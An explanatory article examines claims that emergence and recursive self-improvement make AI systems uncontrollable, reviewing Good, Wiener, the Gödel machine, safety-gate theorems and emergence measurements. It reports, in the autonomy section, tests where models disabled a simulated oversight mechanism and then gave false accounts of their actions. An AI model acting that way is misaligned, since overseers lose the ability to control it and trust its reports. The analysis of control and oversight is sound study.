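# Emergence, recursive self-improvement and claims that large learning systems become autonomous

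## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large learning systems are computer programs that get most of their abilities from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. People have worried about losing control of such machines for as long as computers have existed, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founding figures of computing. Good made the best-known version of the argument in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea stayed theoretical for half a century. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer finds it hard to believe that self-improving AI has gone within a few years from a futurist's thought experiment to something companies openly pursue. One startup, Recursive, exists only to pursue it.

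### The claim in four steps

In its strongest form, the claim that such systems will end up beyond human management is a chain.

1. As a learning system grows, abilities appear in it that its makers did not foresee.
2. Some of these abilities help with building AI, so the system's output feeds back into improving the system, and each round makes the next one faster or better.
3. After enough rounds the whole is too complex, and changes too quickly, for people to follow.
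4. The system therefore escapes human control, or becomes autonomous and acts on its own account.

Conitzer gives a good argument for the later links. Suppose AI does all the work of building its successor, while people only provide hardware and approve each proposed step. At some point they may stop understanding what they approve, and go on approving it because the AI argues that the step is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labeled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, reviewers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system when it argues that a still more capable one is safe. Their approval would then no longer give them meaningful control, even though nobody had decided to give it up.

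The AI company Anthropic gave a related warning in a June 2026 essay on self-improvement. Scientific American reported that the company thinks AI that builds its own successors could raise the risk of people losing control. Anthropic also warned about misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, it said the rare cases in present models might keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

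The weak point is the word "therefore", and a heating system shows how weakly the four steps are connected. If a household fits a bigger boiler, the warm pipes may unexpectedly keep the front path free of ice, but this does not make the boiler any better. A thermostat responds to the effects of its own output, since it switches the heater, the heater warms the room, and the thermostat reads the new temperature. Yet it is one of the easiest machines in the house to control. Even a thermostat that improves by adjusting its schedule from its own records is simple enough for a child to override. In an office tower with a thousand sensors, valves and fans, no engineer can say how warm a given room will be at three o'clock, but the caretaker can still shut the plant down. If the main switch jams with the heat on, the heating is out of control but has no aim of its own.

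Someone who believes the claim can accept all of this and reply that boilers don't do research. On that view, the steps occur together only in systems intelligent enough to work on themselves. That may be right, but it is an empirical claim, and each link needs its own evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise insist that support for one step in an argument about catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway.

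### What a learning system is

In this field, a model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as layers of simple connected units. Most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another.

Training sets the model's numerical weights. An algorithm runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the target as a single number called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Developers choose the data, the design and the loss, but they don't write the resulting abilities into the program, which is why those abilities can surprise them.

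Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer.

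An agent is a model with a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let it browse the web, run programs, create files or pass work to other agents. It pursues a goal with little human oversight. In most products, the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. An agent may keep notes or write itself new tools, but the model itself changes only when a person or an automatic process trains it further.

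### Two meanings of emergence

The first step of the claim is usually called "emergence", a word with two conflicting meanings. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the one that AI researchers mostly use. They call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give three-digit addition as an example: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how many such jumps are real and how many result from how the tests are scored.

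Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a capability is emergent only if it is hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. The difference matters because a jump in performance may surprise someone who has only the test scores of smaller models but be predictable to someone with better measurements.

In complexity science, emergence means that a system reorganises so that a simpler, higher-level description predicts its behaviour. The change need not be surprising or sudden. Krakauer and colleagues use fluids as an example. A molecular account of water has to follow the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Emergence of this kind makes a system easier to control, because people have fewer things to monitor and can act on the system as a whole. This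 is why engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics. An argument that moves from "the system shows emergence" to "nobody can manage it" confuses this meaning of emergence with surprise.

The comparison with physics is also misleading because large-scale order in a crystal arises from huge numbers of simple, near-identical parts alone. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence and put language models in a different class, "knowledge-in", together with brains and economies. Structure in these systems comes from a complicated environment, which for a language model is the vast body of text that training has fitted every weight to. The fact that size produces something new in a crystal is therefore not enough to show that it must do so in a language model. They add that very few of the features people call emergent in language models have much to do with the technical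 sense of the word.

### Self-improvement and loop closure

Many systems improve themselves through bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves its outputs, data or tools against a fixed test and the gains level off. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system improve the means of making later improvements, so that gains can compound. A student who corrects an essay three times is refining it, while one who finds a better way to study and uses it to find a still better way is improving recursively, though those gains may also level off.

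Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" more strictly. The company reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and writes that "We are not there yet". This definition combines whether the gains compound with how much of the cycle runs without a person, which is called loop closure. The two can vary separately.

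Conitzer saw this confusion firsthand in October 2026, when he joined a working group at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group was supposed to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead, but its members soon noticed that they had different processes in mind. One question is whether the term applies when people still do some of the steps and AI only speeds up the rest, which Conitzer thinks already seems to be happening. Another is whether it applies only when people do nothing except supply chips or sign off on proposals.

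He also ran a small test as an ordinary user, asking an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. After that one prompt, the system did the whole job unaided. The model it produced was far weaker than the system itself, which is unsurprising given how little computing power he had. The test clearly illustrates the difference between the two ideas, because an almost fully closed process produced a worse model.

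Self-improving systems can be classified along two axes, and the first is what the system improves. A system may improve its behaviour in use, as when a coding agent runs its program, reads which tests failed and tries again, with its weights unchanged. It may also improve the model itself through training. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the cycle. Some systems improve the evaluator, such as research agents that revise the grading criteria for their own reports. Others improve the research process that produces AI. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, found faster routines for multiplying matrices and better schedules for data centres, and Google used them in its AI infrastructure.

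The other axis is loop closure, or how far the process runs without human review, and any of these four can fall anywhere along it. A programmer might read each of the coding agent's revisions before the next one starts, or she might set the goal, the tests and a stopping rule, then check the result in the morning. It is also possible that nobody checks the work at all.

Closing a loop means replacing a person's judgement with a verifier, which is whatever decides that an output counts as better. The verifier matters more as people check less. A proof checker is the most reliable kind, since it rejects any proof with a gap in it. A test suite is weaker because a faulty program can pass. A model acting as judge can't be trusted beyond its own competence, and a model's confidence in its own answers is easier to obtain but also easier to game.

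### Control

Control is people's ability to predict, correct and stop a system. People can have some of these abilities without the others. The caretaker of the office tower, for example, can stop the heating plant but can't predict what it will do. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Prediction is part of control because people who can't foresee a fault can correct it only after it has done damage.

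"Loss of control" is a much stronger term than "hard to control". Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that provides the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Self-improvement bears most directly on capabilities, so a system could improve enormously and still lack the propensity or the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues set aside a passive version, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own influence fades. Conitzer's rubber-stamping reviewers come close to this.

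How, then, would growing capability and complexity turn into lost control? Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The first term on the right stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. The second stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. If capabilities grow faster than that capacity, the gap widens. The equation is only shorthand, because neither quantity has an agreed scale. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that safeguards may still be more than adequate when the gap is widening, and that a gap that has stayed the same for years may already be unsafe. Evidence that AI is speeding up therefore settles little without a measure of how oversight has changed.

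### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomous" is the most slippery word in the chain, and at least three different properties go by that name.

Operational autonomy means carrying out long tasks without a person stepping in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "autonomy" for the extent to which an agent's design allows it to operate without user involvement. The European Union's machinery rules use the word similarly. They define an autonomous mobile machine as one that keeps up its essential safety functions without "permanent interaction of an operator" (quoted in bidt's glossary entry *autonomous systems*). Designers choose how much of this autonomy to build in, and even a thermostat has a good deal of it.

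Goal autonomy is pursuing ends that nobody assigned. The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines autonomy similarly, as a system's ability to modify its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. It uses "automation" for a system that merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions. By that usage, a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a flat unaided for a year is automated but not autonomous.

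Self-sufficiency is the ability to keep running and improving without people to supply hardware, energy, data or repairs. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed testing for it by asking whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply and data centres, and in time to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct new buildings. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary capabilities, but thought it more likely than not that they would pass the test within ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra calls this a late milestone and suggests weaker ones based on how many people a given population of AIs would need, and whether those people would have to be experts or could just follow the AI's directions.

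None of these guarantees the others. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about robots. It uses "self-sufficiency" more loosely, for a machine's ability to take care of itself, and "self-directedness" for freedom from outside control, and argues that neither guarantees the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because a mistake would have been so expensive. People can also make the opposite error and give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

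A system can also undermine control without having goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that dangerous behaviour requires neither consciousness nor hostility.

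Some definitions of autonomy erase these distinctions. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the top level of autonomy is performing all tasks "without oversight or control", so full autonomy entails loss of control by definition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a more careful account, in which autonomy depends on whether anyone retains authority over the pursuit of the agent's goals, regardless of where the goals came from. An agent whose owner wrote its goals is autonomous if the owner has given up all authority over them, but not if the owner can still revoke or override them. This account is useful for thinking about responsibility, but under it, saying that autonomous systems are beyond human authority only repeats the definition. The last step of the claim can be a discovery only if researchers can observe autonomy and loss of control separately.

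### Which evidence bears on which step

Proofs and philosophical arguments can show what follows if a machine can improve its own design, but not whether any real machine can. The natural test of the claim about unforeseen abilities is to compare models of many sizes and see whether the large models' abilities could have been predicted from the small ones. Training experiments let researchers watch more closely as abilities and unplanned behaviour appear in a model. When that behaviour goes against instructions, it is also evidence about control.

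Researchers can test feedback most directly, by training models on the output of earlier models or letting agents rewrite their own code, and seeing whether the gains compound, level off or turn into losses. Groups of interacting models and the engineering records of large training runs are better for studying complexity, meaning whether people can still predict, diagnose and repair a system with very many parts. Observation inside AI companies shows how much of the real development cycle runs without a person. With growth models, researchers combine such figures with assumptions about how hard each further improvement is to find, and estimate how fast the cycle would then go.

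## Arguments and proofs about machines that improve themselves

### Speed, purpose and will

In 1960 two articles in *Science* took opposite sides on whether a learning machine can escape its makers' control. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His example was an IBM checkers program that scored possible moves by features such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weighting of those features best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

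Wiener thought that people could probably come to understand any machine they built, given enough time. But a fast machine may finish its work before they understand it. Human control depends on feedback. A driver who sees the wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work, and an off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the machine's operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because the limbs send back no signals.

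He added that a machine will carry out a purpose even if it is badly stated. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He therefore argued that people who can't interfere in time should make sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

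Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in September. In passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer has specified, and that it can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed.

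Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported Samuel's reasoning more fully. Samuel said the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that a person couldn't know. He expected programs that would change their own rules, and even machines that would design more powerful machines. But he thought people would have to show them how, and would first have to understand more themselves, so people would stay ahead of the machines.

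The two men disagreed less than they thought. Samuel denied that machines have goal autonomy, the pursuit of ends that nobody assigned. The danger Wiener described requires only operational autonomy, speed and a badly chosen purpose, so his bottle maker could go bankrupt even if Samuel was right that machines have no will. Wiener expected trouble from the very "subsidiary intentions" that Samuel allowed, because a machine that strictly follows rules toward a sensible-looking goal can take steps that nobody wanted.

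Samuel's argument is weaker now in one respect, because he assumed that people must know how a task is done before a machine can do it, whereas the developers of a modern model leave training to find the method. Burck records that Samuel saw a possible exception in a machine as complex as the brain. Researchers were already building small networks that strengthened their own connections after a success. Samuel put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Language models are self-adjusting networks too, though not copies of the brain, and people built them without the understanding that Samuel thought they would need.

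Samuel didn't change his mind about the danger. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. Computers had done good, but few of them learned anything at that time, so their record was a poor test of a warning about machines that learn.

### The intelligence explosion

Wiener's checkers program improved its play but not its method of learning. I. J. Good (1962) went further and imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". His better-known version of this idea appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

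1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third. Suppose that every machine designs a better successor, but each gain is half the size of the one before. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next adds 5 and the one after that 2.5. The total gain never reaches 20, even though every machine is better than the one that designed it. If each gain is the same size and takes the same time, ability rises steadily without an explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to make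 the next one easier, or at least to raise the designer's skill faster than the remaining problems get harder, and Good did not prove that this would happen.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, state the premise more cautiously than he did, saying only that each improvement "might" ease the next. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, discuss its most extreme form, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level reached. Mathematically, such growth becomes infinite within a finite time. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction in finite natural systems usually bends the curve into an S shape long before then. They add that nobody knows where friction will set in for AI research. Growth models express the same premise as a number, the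 returns parameter, which researchers can try to estimate.

Good's conclusion about control was also conditional. According to a book excerpt on Bookmate that quotes him, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He assumed docility for the sake of the argument and didn't argue that the explosion would make the machine disobedient. Someone who accepts all four steps still needs a separate reason to think the machine would disobey.

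### Improvement by proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that never makes a change for the worse, at least by its own measure. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of its program does the ordinary work, while another searches for proofs. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code and whatever is known of the environment, along with a utility function, which is a formula for scoring how well things go. The search is for a proof of one kind of statement:

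expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search

Once the machine has such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem concerns the right-hand side of that inequality, where the value of continuing to search includes every later rewrite the search might find. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore already covers those alternatives. If the axioms are consistent and describe the world correctly, the machine never does better in expectation by waiting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the rewrites it finds will improve it much.

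The Gödel machine is hard to reconcile with the claim that self-improving systems acquire aims of their own. Without human approval, it can improve even the means by which it improves, but it can change its utility function only if the change scores well under its current one. It would have complete operational autonomy but no goal autonomy. If the designer specified the wrong purpose, the machine would rigorously pursue it, and people might not be able to follow its rewritten code.

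Nobody can run the general version, partly because the search would take too long. Even with only two options at each step, a proof of 100 steps is one of about 10^30 candidates. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Guided search is far better than blind search, and AI systems have become good at it. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof.

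The larger obstacle now is stating what to prove. An engineer can state and prove that a new sorting routine gives the same output in fewer steps, but no one has axioms from which to prove that a change to billions of weights would make a language model a better researcher. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, so for some rewrites a proof searcher would never find a proof either way. Engineers have mostly given up on proof and rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, evaluates its rewrites by benchmark scores.

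Zhang and colleagues also propose a threshold that a system must cross to keep improving by itself. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who began studying how a machine could build a copy of itself in the late 1940s. He thought that machines below some critical size could make only simpler machines, but that above it the process could become "explosive" if properly arranged. He concluded that a self-copying machine needs both a working part and a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-improving model likewise needs introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate its own operations and aim changes at them. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can have access to its own complete description. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct an introspective program and prove that it is equivalent, in a certain sense,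 to the Gödel machine.

They judge that present language models have only "quasi-introspection" and remain below the threshold. They call this an assessment of how the models are built, since Kleene's theorem alone doesn't imply it. A system may not need to cross the threshold to build something better than itself. Human engineers improve language models every few months without being able to simulate their own brains, and an AI system that worked as they do could presumably do the same without introspection.

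### Improvement without an outside signal

A Gödel machine has axioms for telling good changes from bad ones. The computer scientist Hector Zenil argued in 2026 that a model with nothing equivalent can't improve without bound, and eventually gets worse, if it repeatedly trains on its own output while the share of outside data falls towards zero.

Part of the reason is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand of a model's output concerns some rare disease, and the next model trains on a thousand sentences of that output. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If so, the next model cannot learn about it, and neither can its successors. Rare material keeps dropping out in this way while common material survives, which is one form of model collapse. Errors also build up, because no outside facts correct them.

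The argument assumes that outside data shrinks to almost nothing and that the model learns only by imitating samples. Few real self-improving systems work that way. Chen and colleagues found that almost every new system for refining a model's answers checks them against something external, such as the result of running a program. Samuel's checkers program also had an outside signal, because the rules of the game determined which games it had won, and that signal was enough for it to become a better player than Samuel.

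A proof checker's signal adds no new facts about the world. A proof can still be new and extremely useful, even though in the information theorist's sense it contains nothing that the axioms didn't already imply. Zenil's limit therefore matters little in mathematics and programming, where checks are strict and easy to run. It matters more for a question such as what a drug does after ten years of use, which a model can't answer from its own output alone.

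### Letting the good changes through

If a system proposes changes to itself faster than people can study them, something has to filter the proposals. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether any filter, or gate, could allow unlimited improvement at limited risk. At each step n the system proposes a change to its parameters, and the gate accepts or rejects it. The symbol δ_n stands for the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe. TPR_n, the true positive rate, is the probability that it accepts a change if it is safe. Scrivens wants two things from the gate:

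- The sum of all the δ_n is finite, so the total risk has a limit.
- The sum of all the TPR_n is infinite, so the system never stops accepting safe changes.

Either is easy alone. A gate that rejects everything has no risk, and one that accepts everything never holds up progress.

Scrivens proves that a classifier usually can't achieve both. A classifier here is any gate that looks at some features of a change and predicts whether it is safe. The main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no set of features separates them perfectly. To accept fewer unsafe changes, the gate then has to become stricter, and it loses safe ones as well. A standard inequality, due to Hölder, limits the exchange:

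TPR_n ≤ C × δ_n^β

The constant C depends on how different the two kinds of change look, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer lets the risk of passing an unsafe change at step n fall as 1/n², from one in 100 at step 10 to one in 10,000 at step 100. The risks at all steps then add up to less than 1.65. If β is three quarters, the acceptance rate for safe changes at step n can be no higher than C/n^1.5. Those rates add up to less than 2.62 × C however long the system runs, so the gate eventually lets almost nothing through.

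The proof covers risks that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Scrivens concedes that if the risk falls more slowly but still has a finite sum, the best classifier may satisfy both conditions. A second theorem covers those cases by capping how many safe changes any classifier can accept in a given number of steps. Suppose there are a million proposals, the total risk is 1, and the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves centred one standard deviation apart. The classifier can then accept at most about 87 safe changes, while a perfectly reliable gate that recognizes half of them accepts 500,000. In three systems that Scrivens tested, the separation was under a tenth of a standard deviation, a figure for which the formula gives fewer than two safe changes.

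In the constructive half of the paper, Scrivens replaces prediction with proof. A gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe has δ_n = 0 at every step, so it can keep accepting changes forever without accumulating risk. The simplest example relies on a known safety margin. If a robot arm passes no closer than 10 centimetres to a wall, and one unit of change in its parameters can move its path by at most 50 centimetres, then any change smaller than 0.2 units is safe, and the gate can prove this without examples of accidents.

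Scrivens tried such a gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with changes limited to 147,456 adjustable numbers. The gate accepted 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but the guarantee depended on an estimate of how strongly the model reacts to change. Scrivens had to limit changes to 17,408 numbers or fewer to get a guarantee that didn't depend on that estimate.

The assumption of overlap fits real AI development well, because companies judge new models largely by tests and a dangerous model can pass the same tests as a safe one. Other assumptions fit less well. Scrivens treats each accepted unsafe change as adding permanently to the risk, but a company can often withdraw a faulty model. Companies also release only a few models a year. Over 100 proposals, the same formula would allow about nine safe changes, which would restrict development heavily but not stop it. The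 result becomes much more serious if AI systems revise themselves thousands of times between human reviews.

The proof-based gate works only where someone can define "safe" precisely. That is possible when safety means not hitting a wall, because the wall's position can be specified, but nobody has a formula for the boundary between helpful and harmful advice. Scrivens's measure of utility also counts the number of safe changes the gate accepts, not how much they help. If every accepted change has to stay within a small distance of one starting point, the system could accept a million changes and hardly improve. To improve much more, it would need a new starting point with its own proven margin.

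### When gains must level off

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when the gains from a coding agent's repeated self-revision level off. Suppose that a program's quality is a number no greater than 1, and that each round raises the expected quality. If the first draft scores 0.6, all future gains together can't exceed 0.4, so they must shrink towards zero. If the gain in every round instead stays above some fixed amount, however small, the score eventually passes any ceiling. That can happen only if the agent keeps gaining access to changes that were out of reach before. They call this the stationarity dichotomy. The gains level off if the set of reachable changes stays fixed, and may still level off if it grows.

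The proof is only a few lines long, and the interesting part is what it counts as growth. A system can still get much better after its model's weights are frozen as a safeguard, because its scaffold can change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop, where a better tool extends what the same hands can do. For example, an agent might write a script for testing one part of a program in isolation, then use it in later rounds to make repairs that it couldn't have checked before. An inspector who looked only at the weights would miss this change.

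The conclusions about frozen models depend on two assumptions that are acknowledged to be unproven. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes. The second is that each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Under both assumptions, a system with frozen weights eventually levels off but may improve unevenly before then.

Whether the final ceiling is realistic depends on what a scaffold may contain. The AI system that Conitzer asked to train a language model from scratch did so without any change to its own weights. With far more computing power, a system might train a model better than itself and pass its work to that model. If the new model counts as part of the scaffold, the original weights do have a ceiling, but it includes everything their successors can do. If the new model counts as a change of weights, the guarantee no longer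 applies. Either way, the theorem puts no useful limit on the kind of self-improvement that worries people most.

The available data don't settle the cause either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran a coding agent 1,650 times on 55 real software problems and saw the gain from each extra round shrink towards zero. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one saved revision to the next. But the same decline appears in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. The reachable set may have been fixed, or work on any program may taper off as it nears completion. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations by holding the model fixed and adding abilities to the scaffold one at a time.

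### What a theorem can settle

A proof can refute a claim that something must always happen, because one counterexample is enough. The Gödel machine, though nobody can build it in full, refutes the claim that a self-improving machine must by its nature drop the goals it started with. It does not refute the claim that the machines companies are building will drop theirs, because that claim is about particular systems, and a theorem applies to those systems only to the extent that they satisfy its assumptions.

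The mathematical distinction between bounded and unbounded growth also has little to do with safety. A system whose nth improvement adds 1/n of a point improves without bound, yet after a million rounds it has gained only about 14 points. Another system might level off only after becoming a thousand times more capable than any person. Only the second is alarming, even though its growth has a ceiling. Someone has to measure a real system to know which sort of curve it is on and how high that curve goes.

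Conitzer thinks the gap in understanding is even wider, because people lack a clear framework for predicting what recursive self-improvement would lead to. It might stall and leave AI somewhat better. He distinguishes three outcomes that people seem to have in mind if it takes off. The mildest is a much stronger version of present AI, which hacks computers and proves theorems with ease but acts mainly in the digital world. In a more drastic one, AI runs factories and builds robots but still reasons in terms people can understand. In the third, AI thinks in concepts people can't grasp, and asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

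He isn't sure how anyone would show that the second outcome is likely and the third is not. The conditions his FAR.AI working group proposed for going ahead reflected this uncertainty, ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Better computer security is a sensible precaution against the mildest outcome but would do little about the third.

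## Measurements of whether new abilities appear without warning

The belief that AI abilities appear without warning comes mostly from one kind of graph. Researchers give the same test to models of increasing size and plot the score against size or against compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The score rises steadily on most tests, but on some it is no better than guessing for several models and then rises sharply.

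### The original measurements

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these sudden rises, each with its own threshold of scale, and called them emergent abilities. Many of their examples come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tests, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The researchers mostly used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve the next problem without further training.

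The best-known case, the jump in three-digit addition described earlier, comes from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares such jumps to the weather on a particular day, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Similarly, performance across many tasks can improve smoothly while a single ability jumps suddenly. Results on easier sums still gave a hint of the jump in three-digit addition. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the 13-billion-parameter model already got two-digit addition and subtraction right half the time.

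A test called Word in Context is better evidence that experts failed to foresee an ability that came with scale. It asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers thought the cause might be the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing when scaled to 540 billion parameters, without the major redesign they had suggested.

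Wei and colleagues also warned that the threshold for an ability can vary. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA models. Better training data can lower the threshold.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a correct answer is 10 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if all 10 tokens are right, which happens with probability p^10.

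| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The left-hand column rises smoothly, and so does answer quality as measured by the number of mistakes, but the exact-match score shows an ability appearing almost from nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same effect from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants, with α negative:

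loss per token = (N/c)^α

chance that one token is right = exp(−loss)

chance that L tokens are all right = exp(−L × loss)

None of these formulas contains a jump, but when L is large, the last quantity stays close to zero until the loss is small and then rises steeply.

Small tests make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which makes it look completely incapable. Large gaps between model sizes add to this impression. The largest GPT-3 model has more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest. GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on addition. If a correct sum needs three digits, each independently and equally likely to be right, these scores correspond to per-digit success rates of about 22%, 43% and 93%. For each doubling in size,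 the raw score rises by about 6 points between the first two models and 19 points between the last two. The per-digit rate rises by about 19 points and then 13, so the acceleration disappears. This correction is rough because carrying means the digits aren't independent.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. If a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31%, it gets no credit, but a tiny shift toward the right option would earn it the full point. The Brier score avoids this by adding up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so small improvements change the score.

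Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, the jumps became smooth curves. They also kept exact-match scoring but added many more questions, and found that even the small models did better than chance. They then made jumps appear in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

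Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appear under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This figure doesn't measure how many of those abilities vanish under a better metric. They could rescore only models whose outputs they could obtain, which left out PaLM and several others. They explicitly leave open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

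Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They noted that exact match can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that small models' loss improved while their scores stayed flat. But they argued that the lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation, since it doesn't account for why the intermediate steps of a long problem improve when they do.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

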